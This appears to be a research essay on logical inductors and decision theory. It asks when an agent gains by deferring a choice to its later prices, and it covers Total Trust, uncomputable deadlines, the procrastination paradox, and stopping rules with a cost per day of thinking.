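By today's prices, then, waiting is worth at least as much as the best immediate action, less the margin and an error that vanishes as n grows. The margin can vanish as well. The theorems allow the weights' formula to change with n, so the agent can use ε = 1/n on question n, and the value of waiting is then ≳ 0. The weighted average of the v_a is also never above M, which gives a more informative result:

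value of waiting ≈ E_n( max_a E_m(U_a) ) − max_a E_n(U_a).

Theorem 4.12.3 replaces the step in Good's proof where the agent judges each option by its conditional expected utility, and Theorem 4.12.1 replaces the averaging at the end. Neither theorem requires a list of what thinking might reveal, or advance knowledge of how the inductor's prices will move or what kind of discovery would move them.

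The guarantee is asymptotic, so on any particular day waiting may still look harmful when it is not, or better than it is. The result also covers only the fixed-payoff form of LIDT, because steps 2 and 4 compare the value of the same variable U_a on two different days. In the conditional form, acting on day n is a different event from acting on day m, and none of the theorems above ensures that the agent correctly values an action it is unlikely to take. The derivation also does not apply if the payoffs depend on when the agent chooses, as they may when someone else is predicting it.

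Research on *tiling* covers the broader question of when an agent will keep its properties over time rather than replace them. Early work concerned agents that had to prove their actions would meet some standard, and Löb's theorem was an obstacle. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility instead. An agent that leaves a choice to its later prices is a simple example of an agent that is content with how it will decide in future.

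### A gain without an expected change

Waiting can be worth something even to an agent that expects no net change in any price. Today's estimate of each action equals the average of tomorrow's estimates, but an agent that waits can choose the action with the highest estimate tomorrow. Because the maximum is a convex function, the average of tomorrow's highest estimate is at least as great as today's highest estimate.

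Suppose an agent can choose either a sure payment of 0.6 or a bet that pays 1 if a certain digit of pi is odd and nothing if it is even. The agent cannot work out the digit today, so the bet has a price of 0.5, and acting now means taking the sure payment. If the agent waits until it knows the digit, it will take the bet when the digit is odd and the sure payment when it is even, which is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. Waiting is therefore worth 0.2 more than acting now. The bet's price will move to 1 or 0, which still averages 0.5, but waiting helps because the agent can switch to the bet if the price rises and still take the sure payment if it falls.

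Getting these numbers from a logical inductor again requires a series of offers, where the n-th concerns the digit at position Ack(n, n) and the digit's parity looks random to traders. The price on day n is then close to 0.5 for large n. For the later day, let f(n) be n plus the number of steps that some fixed program needs to compute the digit. This is enormous, but it is a deferral function, because f(n) can be found by running the program and counting its steps. An efficient trader can work out the digit by day f(n), so the price on that day is close to 0 or 1. The inductor's prices on day n already reflect this, though not which of the two it will be, and its expected value for the better of the two actions on day f(n) approaches 0.8.

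The eighty cents that an hour's computing seemed to be worth in the original bet on a 7 is a gain of the same kind. Less thinking may bring a smaller gain or none. Suppose the agent in the odd-or-even bet can wait only long enough to make some partial progress, which is equally likely to raise or lower the price of the bet by the same amount.

| Later price of the bet | Agent's choice after a fall / after a rise | Expected value of choosing later | Value of waiting |
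|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 or 0.55 | sure payment / sure payment | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | sure payment / bet | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 0 or 1 | sure payment / bet | 0.80 | 0.20 |

In the top row, the agent will know more about the digit later, but nothing it could learn would make the bet better than the sure payment. Waiting has positive value only if the ranking of the actions may change, which is also the condition for a strict gain in Good's theorem. An agent that cared about accurate beliefs for their own sake might still want to wait.

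Pettigrew also explains the gain by saying that the chance to learn adds an option, which fits this case well. Waiting gives the agent something that pays 1 if the digit is odd and 0.6 if it is even, which neither of the original options does. If someone offered exactly that contract today, the agent would value it at 0.8 without thinking about pi, and would have no reason to wait.

### Why the later choice must vary continuously

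The softer rule for choosing on day m matters when a payoff depends on the later prices themselves. Let φ_n be a sentence that is true exactly if its own price on day m is below 0.5. Such sentences exist for the same reason as sentences that refer to today's price, and the price of φ_n on day m settles extremely close to 0.5. The agent's choice does not affect the market's prices, so a bet on φ_n has a fixed payoff in the sense the derivation requires.

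Suppose an agent can choose between a bet that pays 1 if φ_n is true and a sure payment of 0.5. If it waits until day m and then follows LIDT, it takes whichever has the higher value under that day's prices, with ties going to the bet. If the price of φ_n is then 0.5 or more, the agent takes the bet, but φ_n is false and it gets nothing. If the price is below 0.5, the agent takes the sure payment of 0.5, but φ_n is true and the bet would have paid 1. By Theorem 4.12.2, the price of φ_n on day n is about 0.5, so waiting is worth about 0.25 by that day's prices. Taking the sure payment at once is worth 0.5, so waiting would lose the agent about half that value even though thinking is free.

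With the continuous weights, the loss disappears. For any fixed margin ε, the price of φ_n on day m is so close to 0.5 that the bet and the sure payment end up with nearly equal weights. The agent gets about half of each, worth about 0.25 apiece, for a total of about 0.5, the same as acting now.

The reason is the one that led Garrabrant and colleagues to require continuous orders from traders. A sharp rule reacts to which side of the threshold the price falls on, and for φ_n that alone determines whether the sentence is true. A continuous rule cannot react to a difference too small for any efficient trader to exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues use continuous thresholds in the Self-Trust theorem for the same purpose, and remark that a version with sharp thresholds would be false. The inductor should give φ_n a very low probability conditional on the later price of φ_n being exactly 0.5, since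 φ_n is then false, but a probability of roughly 0.5 conditional on that price being extremely close to 0.5.

LIDT as defined is a sharp rule, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to an agent that runs LIDT on the later day. But the sharp and soft rules agree whenever the best action on day m is ahead of the rest by more than ε, because the soft rule then gives that action all the weight. This happens with the digit of pi, whose price ends up near 0 or 1 while the sure payment stays at 0.6. The rules differ only on near-ties, where the sharp rule ordinarily loses little because the actions are about equally good. It loses much only if the payoffs also depend on which action comes out slightly ahead.

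An agent that cannot divide its stake would need randomness to apply the soft rule. Garrabrant and colleagues note that one can build a logical inductor with access to randomness by adding one random bit to the market each day. The draw must come after the prices the agent acts on, so that no trader can anticipate it.

### Letting an expert choose

Dorst and colleagues arrive at a similar connection between trust and choice from the philosophy of expertise. They propose that to defer to an expert is to prefer, for every decision one might face, to let the expert's probabilities make the choice. Replace the expert by the inductor on day m, and this is an agent for which free waiting never has a negative value, whatever the list of actions. They then ask how one's own opinions must relate to the expert's for this to hold, and the answer is a condition they call Total Trust. For every quantity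 X and every threshold t,

E( X | the expert's expected value for X is at least t ) ≥ t.

They prove that Total Trust and the preference for letting the expert choose are equivalent. It is easy to see why the preference requires Total Trust. Suppose the condition fails for some X and t, so that you expect less than t from X on the occasions when the expert expects at least t. Now consider a choice between X and a fixed payment slightly below t. The expert will take X on just those occasions, when you would rather have had the payment. You therefore do better to take the payment yourself than to let the expert decide.

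Theorem 4.12.3 gives an approximate version of Total Trust for an inductor's later prices, with errors that vanish and thresholds that are not sharp. The bundle of goods is the quantity X, and 70 cents is the threshold. The bet on φ_n shows why the thresholds can't be sharp. Given that the price of φ_n on day m is at least 0.5, φ_n has probability 0, so Total Trust with a sharp threshold fails. By the equivalence, there must then be some decision that the agent should not leave to the later day, and the choice between that bet and the sure payment is one.

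The work on experts also explains why the derivation above uses Theorem 4.12.3 and not the better-known Self-Trust theorem. Self-Trust concerns sentences, which are either true or false, while payoffs can take many values. An agent can trust its later opinion on every sentence without trusting it to choose, although an earlier paper by Dorst had conjectured that the first kind of trust implies the second. In the counterexample there are three possibilities, to which you give the probabilities 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. An expert with one of three possible sets of opinions passes the test of trust for every proposition, including conditional ones. The decision is whether to accept a gamble that pays 29, −3 or −13 in the three possibilities. By your probabilities its expected value is −0.26, so you would decline. By the expert's it is 6.9, 0.3 or 0.6, depending on which set of opinions the expert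 has, so letting the expert choose always means accepting a gamble that you expect to lose.

Philosophers had often used a stronger condition than Total Trust, called Reflection, which requires you to adopt exactly the expert's probabilities when you learn what they are. Dorst and colleagues show that Reflection is impossible to satisfy with an expert who may be unsure of its own probabilities. Suppose exactly one of a and b is true, and the expert's probability for a is 0.7 if a is true and 0.4 if b is true. If you learn that its probability for a is 0.7, you can infer that a is true, so you should be certain of a, not 70 percent sure. It can still be a good idea to let such an expert choose for you. If you are undecided between a and b, and the expert's probability for the true one will be 0.9 if that is a and 0.8 if that is b, its opinion will be nearer to the truth than yours in either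 case. A logical inductor also needs the weaker condition, since on day m it cannot tell whether its price for φ_n is above or below 0.5.

Dorst and colleagues also prove that Total Trust is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A corresponding result holds for *Local Trust*, where one trusts the expert on only a single question. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, require that a good reasoner thinking about a hard problem expect her later beliefs about it to be more accurate than her current ones. By the equivalence, a reasoner who meets this requirement on every such measure will also be willing to leave any choice that depends on the problem to her later self, as long as she loses nothing by waiting.

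## What another day of thinking buys and what it costs

By today's prices, waiting without a penalty is worth at least zero, apart from an error that approaches zero over time. An agent making a single decision needs to know how large the error is on the day it decides, but the theorem doesn't bound the error on any given day. For example, the criterion allows every price on day 23 to be zero. An agent that had to choose that day would then value the sure 0.6, the bet on an odd digit and waiting all at zero.

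The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct has a stronger property than the criterion demands, though not one that helps much here. On day n it simulates the first n traders on a fixed list. The k-th trader enters the mixture once for each whole-dollar budget b, with weight 2^−(k+b). The algorithm then picks prices at which the whole mixture can gain at most 2^−n dollars that day, however the sentences turn out. Over all days the mixture therefore gains less than a dollar. Its members keep to their budgets, so between them they can lose at most two dollars. It follows that the k-th trader with budget b always gains less than

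3 × 2^(k+b) dollars.

This caps the total cost of the mistakes the trader can spot. For the hundredth trader with a budget of one dollar, the cap is about 7.6 × 10^30 dollars. If that trader earns ten cents on each mispriced sentence, the bound allows more than 10^31 mispriced sentences and does not limit which days they fall on. The trader has no influence on prices before day 100. The traders are listed in an arbitrary order, so one that could spot a simple and useful pattern may come very late.

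If the agent instead judges its prices by their record, the record can mislead it even when the prices are right. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence of sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in each cluster are all true if the cluster's own very remote digit of pi is even, and all false otherwise. A reasoner who cannot predict these digits should price each sentence at one half. But if the cluster of 1,000 turns out true, at least 90 percent of all the sentences so far have been true by its end. If the next cluster, of 10,000, turns out false, the figure drops to 10 percent or less. Prices of one half were right throughout, but they would look badly wrong when compared with either figure. If the answer to each question arrives before the next one comes up, an inductor's average error does tend to zero, but that result is also asymptotic.

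### No computable deadline

No program can take any sentence φ and tolerance ε and return a day after which the price of φ always exceeds 1 − ε, provided that φ is a theorem. Proposition 5.5.1 of Garrabrant and colleagues proves this for every logical inductor whose theory Γ can represent computable functions. Such a program would solve the agent's problem of deciding how long to think.

The proof shows that such a program could decide whether any given sentence φ is provable. It would run two searches side by side:

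- look for a proof of φ, and answer "provable" on finding one;
- look for a whole number b and a day n later than f(φ, 1/b) on which the price of φ is 1 − 1/b or less, and answer "not provable" on finding them.

If φ is a theorem, the first search eventually succeeds and the second never does, by the definition of f. If φ is not a theorem, the first search never succeeds, but the second does, because the price of an unprovable sentence has a limit strictly below 1. So one of the searches always ends with the right answer. But no program can decide provability in a theory this strong, because if the theory is sound, such a program could also decide whether any given program halts.

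The argument depends on the claim about unprovable sentences, which can be shown with a trader that sells one share of φ when the price passes 1/2, another when it passes 3/4, another at 7/8, and so on. If φ is true, the trader loses at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or one dollar. If φ is false, it keeps at least 50 cents on every share. Since Γ never proves φ, a world in which φ is false always remains plausible. If the price approached 1, the trader would sell more and more shares, and its possible gains would be unlimited.

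A program therefore cannot, in general, follow the instruction "think until the price is within ε of the truth", even if it watches the prices as they come in. A rule that always stopped, and stopped only when the price was that close, would itself be a program for computing f. The agent can wait for a proof or a refutation, but if neither exists it will wait forever.

The proposition concerns a rule for every sentence at once, but for some questions the agent can work out a deadline. For the billionth digit of pi, it can bound the number of steps a program needs to compute the digit, and from that the length of a proof of the answer. It then knows a day by which the deductive process will contain that proof, and it can read the answer there without consulting the price.

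Similar limits appear in related subjects. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) uses the halting problem to show a limit on ordinary trading against price paths that a program generates: no general method can compute, from the size of the program's description, how long a trader must wait for an event in the market. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) deals with an ideal method of prediction that gives weight to every possible program. An algorithm can approximate the ideal by refining its estimates for as long as it runs, but extra time can substantially improve a key bound only after "an unfathomable amount of time", because the waiting times grow like the busy beaver numbers. These numbers measure how long short programs can run before they halt, and they outgrow every computable function.

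### How prices move

Even without a deadline, what the agent can gain by waiting depends on the kind of question it faces, which it may know. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. For each input n, the sentence "the output on n is 0, 1 or 2" is still a theorem, because running the program proves it. The inductor learns to price the n-th such sentence near 1 by day n, however long the program takes. If the agent is offered a choice between a bet on that sentence and a sure payment of 0.9, then for large n it should take the bet at once, because running the program to the end would only confirm the choice.

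Now suppose the bet pays only if the output is 0, the sure payment is 0.4, and the outputs look random to traders, with a third of them 0. The bet's price on day n is about 1/3, so an agent acting now takes the 0.4. An agent that waits for the output can expect 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.4 = 0.6, so waiting is worth 0.2. The program and the delay are the same as in the first case, but here waiting helps because no efficient trader can anticipate the answer.

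The Preemptive Learning theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues generalizes the first case. If, after some point in the sequence, the price of every φ_n will eventually reach at least p, then the price of φ_n on day n is already approximately at least p. So when a pattern makes a rise certain, most of the rise has happened by the time the question comes up. The choice of day n for the n-th sentence matters little. If a sequence of theorems is split into its even-numbered and odd-numbered members, the theorem applies to each half. The inductor must therefore learn to assign high prices to two new members a day, and similar arguments extend this to any polynomial rate.

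By contrast, the price of a claim about an unpredictable digit, such as "the digit at position Ack(n, n) is a 7", stays near 0.1 until the digit can be computed, and then goes to 0 or 1. On almost every day before that, one more day of thinking changes nothing that matters to the bet, so an agent that looked only one day ahead would value it at about zero, even if the whole wait were worth a lot.

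Many prices move in smaller steps between these extremes. For example, an inductor may face groups of seven sentences in which exactly three are true, though it is hard to tell which. It learns to keep the seven prices in each group adding up to about 3. If it then refutes one sentence, that price falls to zero and the others must rise to make up the difference, so a bet on one sentence can gain from a discovery about another. A contract that pays a dollar for each true sentence in the group gains nothing from these discoveries, because it was always worth three dollars.

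Waiting never resolves a sentence φ that Γ can neither prove nor refute. Peano arithmetic, for example, can neither prove nor refute the sentence that expresses its own consistency. If shares pay out only on proof, as in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), a share in an undecidable sentence never pays. Its price still converges to a limit strictly between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this limit is at least C × 2^−κ(φ) and at most 1 − C × 2^−κ(φ), where κ(φ) is the length of the shortest program that outputs φ and C is a positive constant. These bounds therefore keep the price of a simple undecidable sentence further from 0 and 1 than they keep the price of a very complicated one.

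More thinking can still improve a bet on such a sentence, because the price may move from 0.3 to 0.6 before it settles. But the agent has no general way to tell whether the price has settled. A price that has stayed near 0.4 for a million days may belong to a theorem with a very long proof, to a sentence that Γ will refute, or to one that Γ cannot decide. A better program could not remove the last possibility by getting every arithmetical sentence right. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) contains a proof that no Gaifman–Snir probability function, a kind that tracks the truth in arithmetic, is definable in the language of arithmetic, so none is computable.

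### Must beliefs keep improving?

A logical inductor's limiting prices do not themselves meet the logical induction criterion, so another day of thinking is not necessarily a step towards the best beliefs an inductor could have. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* shows that no market whose prices never change can meet the criterion.

A trader can exploit a market whose prices never change. One way uses a tree of unproved sentences about an infinite string of bits, where level m has one sentence for each possible beginning of length m. Exactly one sentence on each level is true, so the 2^m prices on that level must add up to 1, and at least one of them is 2^−m or less. The trader goes through all the sentences in turn, each day selling whatever it holds and spending one dollar on the next sentence. Because prices never change, it always gets its dollar back, and it never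 has more than a dollar at risk. When it reaches a sentence priced at 2^−m or less, its dollar buys at least 2^m shares, each worth a dollar if the sentence is true. Its possible gains therefore have no limit.

The post takes this as a sign that the criterion is too strong, since it constrains how prices approach their limit as well as where they end up. It suggests two ways to weaken the criterion. One is to ignore gains that arise only in a set of worlds with probability zero. The other is to count a trader as successful only if its value tends to infinity, which would exclude this trader because it is usually a dollar down and only occasionally has a large possible gain. A commenter objects that the second change would still rule out constant prices. A trader could form a growing conjunction, "φ_1 and φ_2 and …", whose price falls at least as fast as 2^−n, spend 2^−n dollars on it at the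 n-th step, and keep its shares. If all the sentences were true, the trader's value would grow without limit.

Abram Demski, replying to a reader who found the result troubling, called it puzzling but far from damning. He took the reader's worry to be that updating should lead towards a state of maximal knowledge. Demski answered that logical inductors fit this intuition in another way, because they eventually trust their future opinions more than their present ones. He also recalled unpublished work on a weaker criterion that does allow constant prices, for which Sam Eisenstat did most of the proof. He said that a single method that met the weaker criterion for every deductive process would also meet the original one, so relaxing the definition would change little for a method meant to work generally.

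For an agent deciding whether to wait, Demski's first point matters more. The criterion forces prices to keep changing, but it does not require each day's prices to be better than the last. An agent that waits from day 22 to the ruined day 23 gives up sensible prices for useless ones. The trust that Demski describes holds only in the limit, so it does not rule this out.

### What a day costs

How much computation a day takes depends on the algorithm. On day n, the published algorithm takes the first n entries of a list that pairs every program with every polynomial time limit. It runs each program up to its limit and discards the output if it is not a valid order. It then scales each order down so that its trader cannot overspend its budget. To do this, it checks every plausible combination of truth values for the sentences that trader has traded so far. Finally, it combines the results into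 one large order and looks for prices that keep that order's gain within the day's limit.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist but does not supply them, so the algorithm tries lists of rational prices one by one until it finds one that works. If the combined order involves 50 sentences, there are 2^50 ways to assign true and false to them, or about 10^15, and the algorithm may have to check them all for a single list of prices. The next day, it has to handle another trader and a longer history. Garrabrant and colleagues call the runtime "abysmal" but give no figure, because the runtime depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and the rational numbers.

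The agent can't skip ahead either, because each day's prices depend on those of all earlier days. The wait in the odd-or-even bet lasts as many days as the digit program takes steps, so it requires running an entire simulated market for every step of the program. Running the program directly would give the digit with less computation.

A different inductor might need less computation per day. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between the time it takes to compute day n's prices and how quickly prices approach their limits, but leave its size as an open question. If days are shorter, the agent may have to wait for more of them. They also suggest a practical experiment that covers a limited subject, allows only traders that run in constant or linear time, and uses a standard approximation method such as gradient descent to find nearly stable prices. A market with weaker traders would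 lose some of the properties proved for the original. One would have to check whether these include its trust in later prices, on which the value of waiting depends.

The September 2026 survey *Math for AI safety* still presents the 2016 construction as an answer for a bounded agent waiting for proofs, and it describes no faster one. It lists a related open problem for agents that rely on proofs alone. Suppose each of two programs cooperates if it finds a proof, at most k symbols long, that the other will cooperate. Both cooperate once k is large enough, but how large k must be is unknown. According to the survey, a good bound for one standard proof system would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". An agent planning its thinking with a logical inductor would need a similar result.

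### Choosing what to think about

Even a fast inductor might spend most of its day on matters irrelevant to the agent's decision. Garrabrant and colleagues list *decision rationality* as a requirement, meaning that a reasoner should be able to work on the particular claims that matter to a decision, as efficiently as its computing resources allow. To assess Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, the reasoner should concentrate on sentences that might imply or refute it. Their algorithm doesn't do this, and they see no obvious way to direct it toward chosen claims. Its traders buy and sell whatever their programs specify, and new traders join in the order they are listed.

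As a result, the agent in the bet on pi cannot have its inductor spend an hour on the digit alone. It can only run the inductor for another day on everything, and some tiny part of that work may concern pi. The value of waiting is the same whichever part of the day's work produces the gain, but the agent has to do all of the work.

Garrabrant and colleagues speculate that a separate algorithm could manage the computing budget. It would use a partly trained inductor to predict which mathematical facts are likely to bear on the question, and direct its resources to those. Sometimes it would decide that training the inductor further was the best use of its resources. In the bet on pi, such an algorithm could choose between acting at once, running a program that computes the digit, and running the inductor for another day. The inductor's current prices could help it compare the three, because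 a computation determines the payoff of running the digit program and then taking the better option, just as it determines the payoff of waiting.

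## Choosing when to stop thinking

An agent that can put a price on "choose on day m" may still never choose if thinking longer carries no penalty. Suppose it can choose between a sure 0.6 and a bet that a certain digit of pi is odd, and it learns the digit on day 5. The bet's price then goes to 0 or 1, so the agent knows which option it wants. But choosing on day 6 would bring the same payoff as choosing on day 5. If the agent breaks ties by waiting, it waits on day 5 and every day after, and never receives a payoff.

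The agent's prices are all correct, since choosing on day 6 would be worth as much as choosing on day 5. But the value of waiting derived earlier assumes the agent will choose on day m, and an agent that decides again each day whether to wait never chooses.

### The button and the wine

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, described a trap of this kind in 2013 and called it the *procrastination paradox*. An endless line of agents passes a button, one agent at each step. An agent gets 1 if it or any later agent presses the button, and 0 otherwise. Each agent leaves the button alone if it can prove that a later agent will press it, and otherwise presses it. The first agent reasons that the second will either press the button or have a proof that a later agent will. Since the second agent's proofs are reliable, the first concludes that someone after it will press the button,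 and leaves it alone. Every other agent can reason the same way, in an induction with no base case, so nobody presses the button.

Replacing proofs with probabilities does not by itself avoid the procrastination paradox. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) mentions a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that uses probabilities to get around Löb's theorem. That system falls into the paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems.

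A logical inductor does better here, provided that the agent prices what will actually happen. Suppose the agent on day n presses the button if the price of "some later agent presses" is below 1, and otherwise leaves it alone. If nobody ever pressed, the sentence "someone presses" would be false, so a sound theory could not prove it, and the price of an unprovable sentence has a limit strictly below 1. Each day's record would show that nobody had pressed so far, which makes "some later agent presses" equivalent to "someone presses", so the two prices would converge. The price of "some later agent presses" would therefore fall below 1 on some day, and that day's agent would press. This contradicts the assumption that nobody ever pressed, so some agent must press.

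This escape has no set time, and it depends on the agents acting on even the smallest difference in price. If they pressed the button only when the price fell below 0.99, for instance, the price might settle at 0.995 and they would never press it.

In the button problem, the agents lose nothing by delaying as long as someone presses. John Pollock's EverBetter Wine (*Noûs*, 1983; reprinted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem*, 2013) improves with every day in the cellar and never goes off. Suppose it is worth n/(n+1) on day n (1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4). Drinking it on any day is worse than waiting until the next, and never drinking it is worst of all, so there is no best day to drink it. The problem does not require unlimited value, since this wine is never worth more than 1. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) has a similar case, in which an agent can tap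 a reservoir or maintain it for another step. An agent that believes in an infinite horizon maintains it forever.

The same work describes a gambler whose winnings grow with each toss of a coin but vanish at the first tails, when the gambler also loses something more. A naive calculation assigns infinite expected value to never quitting, though a player who never quits is sure to lose. The calculation counts winnings the player will never collect. An agent that keeps valuing the wine at tomorrow's price makes the same error. If it instead priced its own eventual payoff, an inductor's prices would lead it to drink eventually, as before. If it never drank, the price of "I drink some day" would have a limit below 1, and the wine would one day be worth more than that limit, so the agent would drink it. But if the limit were 1 − 10^−30, that day might be about 10^30 days away.

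Philosophers disagree about whether standard decision theory is at fault in such cases. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) imagine a man in Purgatory to whom God offers two days in Heaven in return for one day in Hell. He accepts, and every evening as he leaves Hell he gets the same offer again, with the new days in Heaven added to those he has already earned. He accepts every time and spends eternity in Hell. Arntzenius and colleagues reject simply banning infinite cases from decision theory. They also don't consider the pattern of his choices irrational, because he faces only one choice at a time and each choice was right. They blame his inability to bind himself. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) replies that it has surprising consequences in other debates to hold that disasters never count against a decision rule if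 they befall only agents who cannot bind themselves. He suggests rejecting this defence.

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers another solution, which is to judge whole strategies by whether they produce some satisfactory amount of value instead of the most value. This permits drinking on any sufficiently late day but rules out never drinking. The drawback is that an act becomes right because of the strategy it belongs to rather than its own consequences.

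An agent has less need of these repairs if it has a deadline or if thinking longer lowers its payoff. With a deadline on day 30, it drinks the wine on day 30. If it is charged a fee for each day, or if later payoffs are discounted, the best day to drink comes much sooner.

| Day | Value of the wine | Less 0.02 for each day waited | Discounted by 5 percent a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
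| 2 | 0.667 | 0.647 | 0.633 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.710 | 0.677 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.740 | 0.686 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.753 | 0.679 |
| 6 | 0.857 | 0.757 | 0.663 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.755 | 0.643 |

The best day to stop is day 6 with the fee and day 4 with the discount. Either one also settles the tie in the bet on pi, because waiting after the digit has arrived only lowers the payoff. The fee must not shrink too fast. If each day's fee were half of what the wine gained that day, waiting would always be better and the puzzle would return. Discounting works in general only because payoffs have a ceiling. If a wine's value grew ten percent a day without limit, waiting would still be better under a five percent daily discount.

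### Three stopping rules

From here on, let a day of thinking cost c, in the same units as the payoffs, and let ties go to acting. The simplest rule looks one day ahead. On day n, the agent thinks for another day only if

E_n( max_a E_{n+1}(U_a) ) − max_a E_n(U_a) > c.

The left side is the value of waiting from the earlier derivation, with tomorrow as the later day. The rule needs only this one comparison, and it works well on questions where a little news arrives each day and gradually tapers off. On the digit of pi, it makes the agent stop too early. With a penalty of 0.02 for each day of waiting, the agent on day 0 sees that tomorrow's price will almost certainly still be near 0.5, so the gain from waiting a day is about zero and it takes the sure 0.6.

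A second rule compares several days at once. For each candidate day m, the agent works out

E_n( max_a E_m(U_a) ) − c × (m − n),

and picks the day for which this is highest, where m = n means acting now. For the digit, the candidates from day 1 to day 4 are worth 0.58, 0.56, 0.54 and 0.52. Day 5 is worth 0.8 − 5 × 0.02 = 0.7, and each day after it is worth 0.02 less than the day before. The agent should therefore wait until day 5, and it does better by 0.1 than the agent that looked one day ahead. The expected gain from the digit is 0.2 and the wait takes five days, so the agent breaks even at 0.04 a day. Above that price it should take the 0.6 at once.

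An agent that follows this rule picks a day in advance, but what it learns while waiting may make another day better. Suppose the digit takes either five days or twenty, with even chances, and the agent will find out on day 2 which it is. Choosing on day 5 is worth 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.6, and choosing on day 20 is worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. No fixed day beats acting at once, so the agent acts at once and gets 0.6. It would do better to wait until day 2, then continue to day 5 if the computation is the short one and act right away if it isn't. That plan is worth 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.1) + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.04) = 0.63.

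Backward induction finds such plans. It needs a deadline, say day T, on which the agent must act. Let V_T be the value of the best action on day T. For every earlier day, set

V_n = max( max_a E_n(U_a), E_n(V_{n+1}) − c ),

and stop on the first day on which the first term is at least as large as the second. If the digit is sure to arrive on day 5 and the deadline is day 8, V_5 will be 1 or 0.6, depending on the digit, and on day 4 the agent expects 0.8. So V_4 is 0.78, V_3 is 0.76, and the figure goes on falling by 0.02 a day back to V_0 = 0.70. The agent waits, and on day 5 it stops, because nothing later could repay another 0.02. If the deadline were day 4 instead, every V would equal 0.6 and the agent would act at once. In the example with two possible arrival times, V_0 comes to 0.63.

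The rules are ordered from weakest to strongest, in that each can copy what the previous one would do on a given day. They are also ordered by how much the agent must forecast. The last rule requires it to predict both its later prices and its own later decisions about whether to keep thinking.

### Which rules the theorems support

The one-step rule and the best-fixed-day rule both rely on the earlier formula for the value of waiting, which holds for one deferral function at a time. "Tomorrow" is a deferral function, so the theorems support the one-step rule. They also support the best-fixed-day rule if the list of candidates is finite and does not change, for example "now, tomorrow, in five days, and on day 2n". The estimated value of each candidate then has an error that vanishes as n grows, so the largest error vanishes too. An agent that picks the highest estimate loses at most twice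 that largest error. If the list grows with n, as it does for an agent that considers every day up to day 2n, the largest error may not vanish even if the error for each candidate does. One would need a further argument to show that it vanishes.

The fee adds no uncertainty because it is known in advance. As in the derivation, formulas must determine the actions' payoffs, and the choice on the later day must vary continuously with that day's prices.

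The inductor can price V_{n+1} because it is the output of a program. But backward induction also requires V_{n+1} to match what the agent will actually get by following the rule from day n + 1, which depends on V_{n+2}, and so on up to the deadline. Each step adds an error. If the errors vanish, their total also vanishes when the deadline always comes five days after the question, but it need not when the deadline comes n days after. An error of 0.001 at each step would add up to 0.005 over five days and, in the worst case, to the whole range of payoffs over a thousand.

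The errors also tend to add up in one direction. The agent takes the larger of two estimates at every link, and an estimate is more likely to be the larger one when it is too high. Suppose the agent overestimates the value of waiting until tomorrow by 0.03 every day, and the daily fee is 0.02. Even after the digit has arrived, the agent will expect to gain 0.01 by waiting, so it will keep waiting until the deadline. The fee prevents this procrastination only if it is larger than the error. A constant fee eventually stays above the error, because the error vanishes, but nobody can calculate from which day. If the fee shrinks as n grows, perhaps because computing gets cheaper, it may stay below the error forever.

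The decision to stop has the same weakness as the decision between actions, because both depend on a sharp threshold. The agent can soften the stopping threshold in the same way, by stopping with a probability that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 across a narrow band around it.

### The value of a computation

Computer scientists and economists studied this problem long before anyone defined a logical inductor. In 1968, James Matheson applied the theory of the value of information to analysis and computation, and I. J. Good proposed using the same idea to control search in chess. Good later used the name "Type II rationality" for deciding optimally how much to think before acting. In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this into a theory of sequential choice between computations. They defined the *value of computation* for a computation c and a state of belief b. *Learning to select computations*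 (2017) restates it as the expected improvement in the decision if the agent performs c in state b and then continues optimally, minus the utility lost by performing all these computations. The agent should stop when no computation has a positive value. The definition covers later computations as well as the next one, as backward induction does, but Russell and Wefald also used a one-step approximation. They applied the theory to a program for the board game Othello, with encouraging results.

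*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) proves several results relating the approximation to the ideal. Its agent has a list of actions with unknown utilities between 0 and 1 and a list of computations, each of which lowers the agent's total utility by c and returns some evidence about the actions' utilities. Unlike an agent with a logical inductor, it starts with a probability model of what every computation might return, and it updates by Bayes' theorem.

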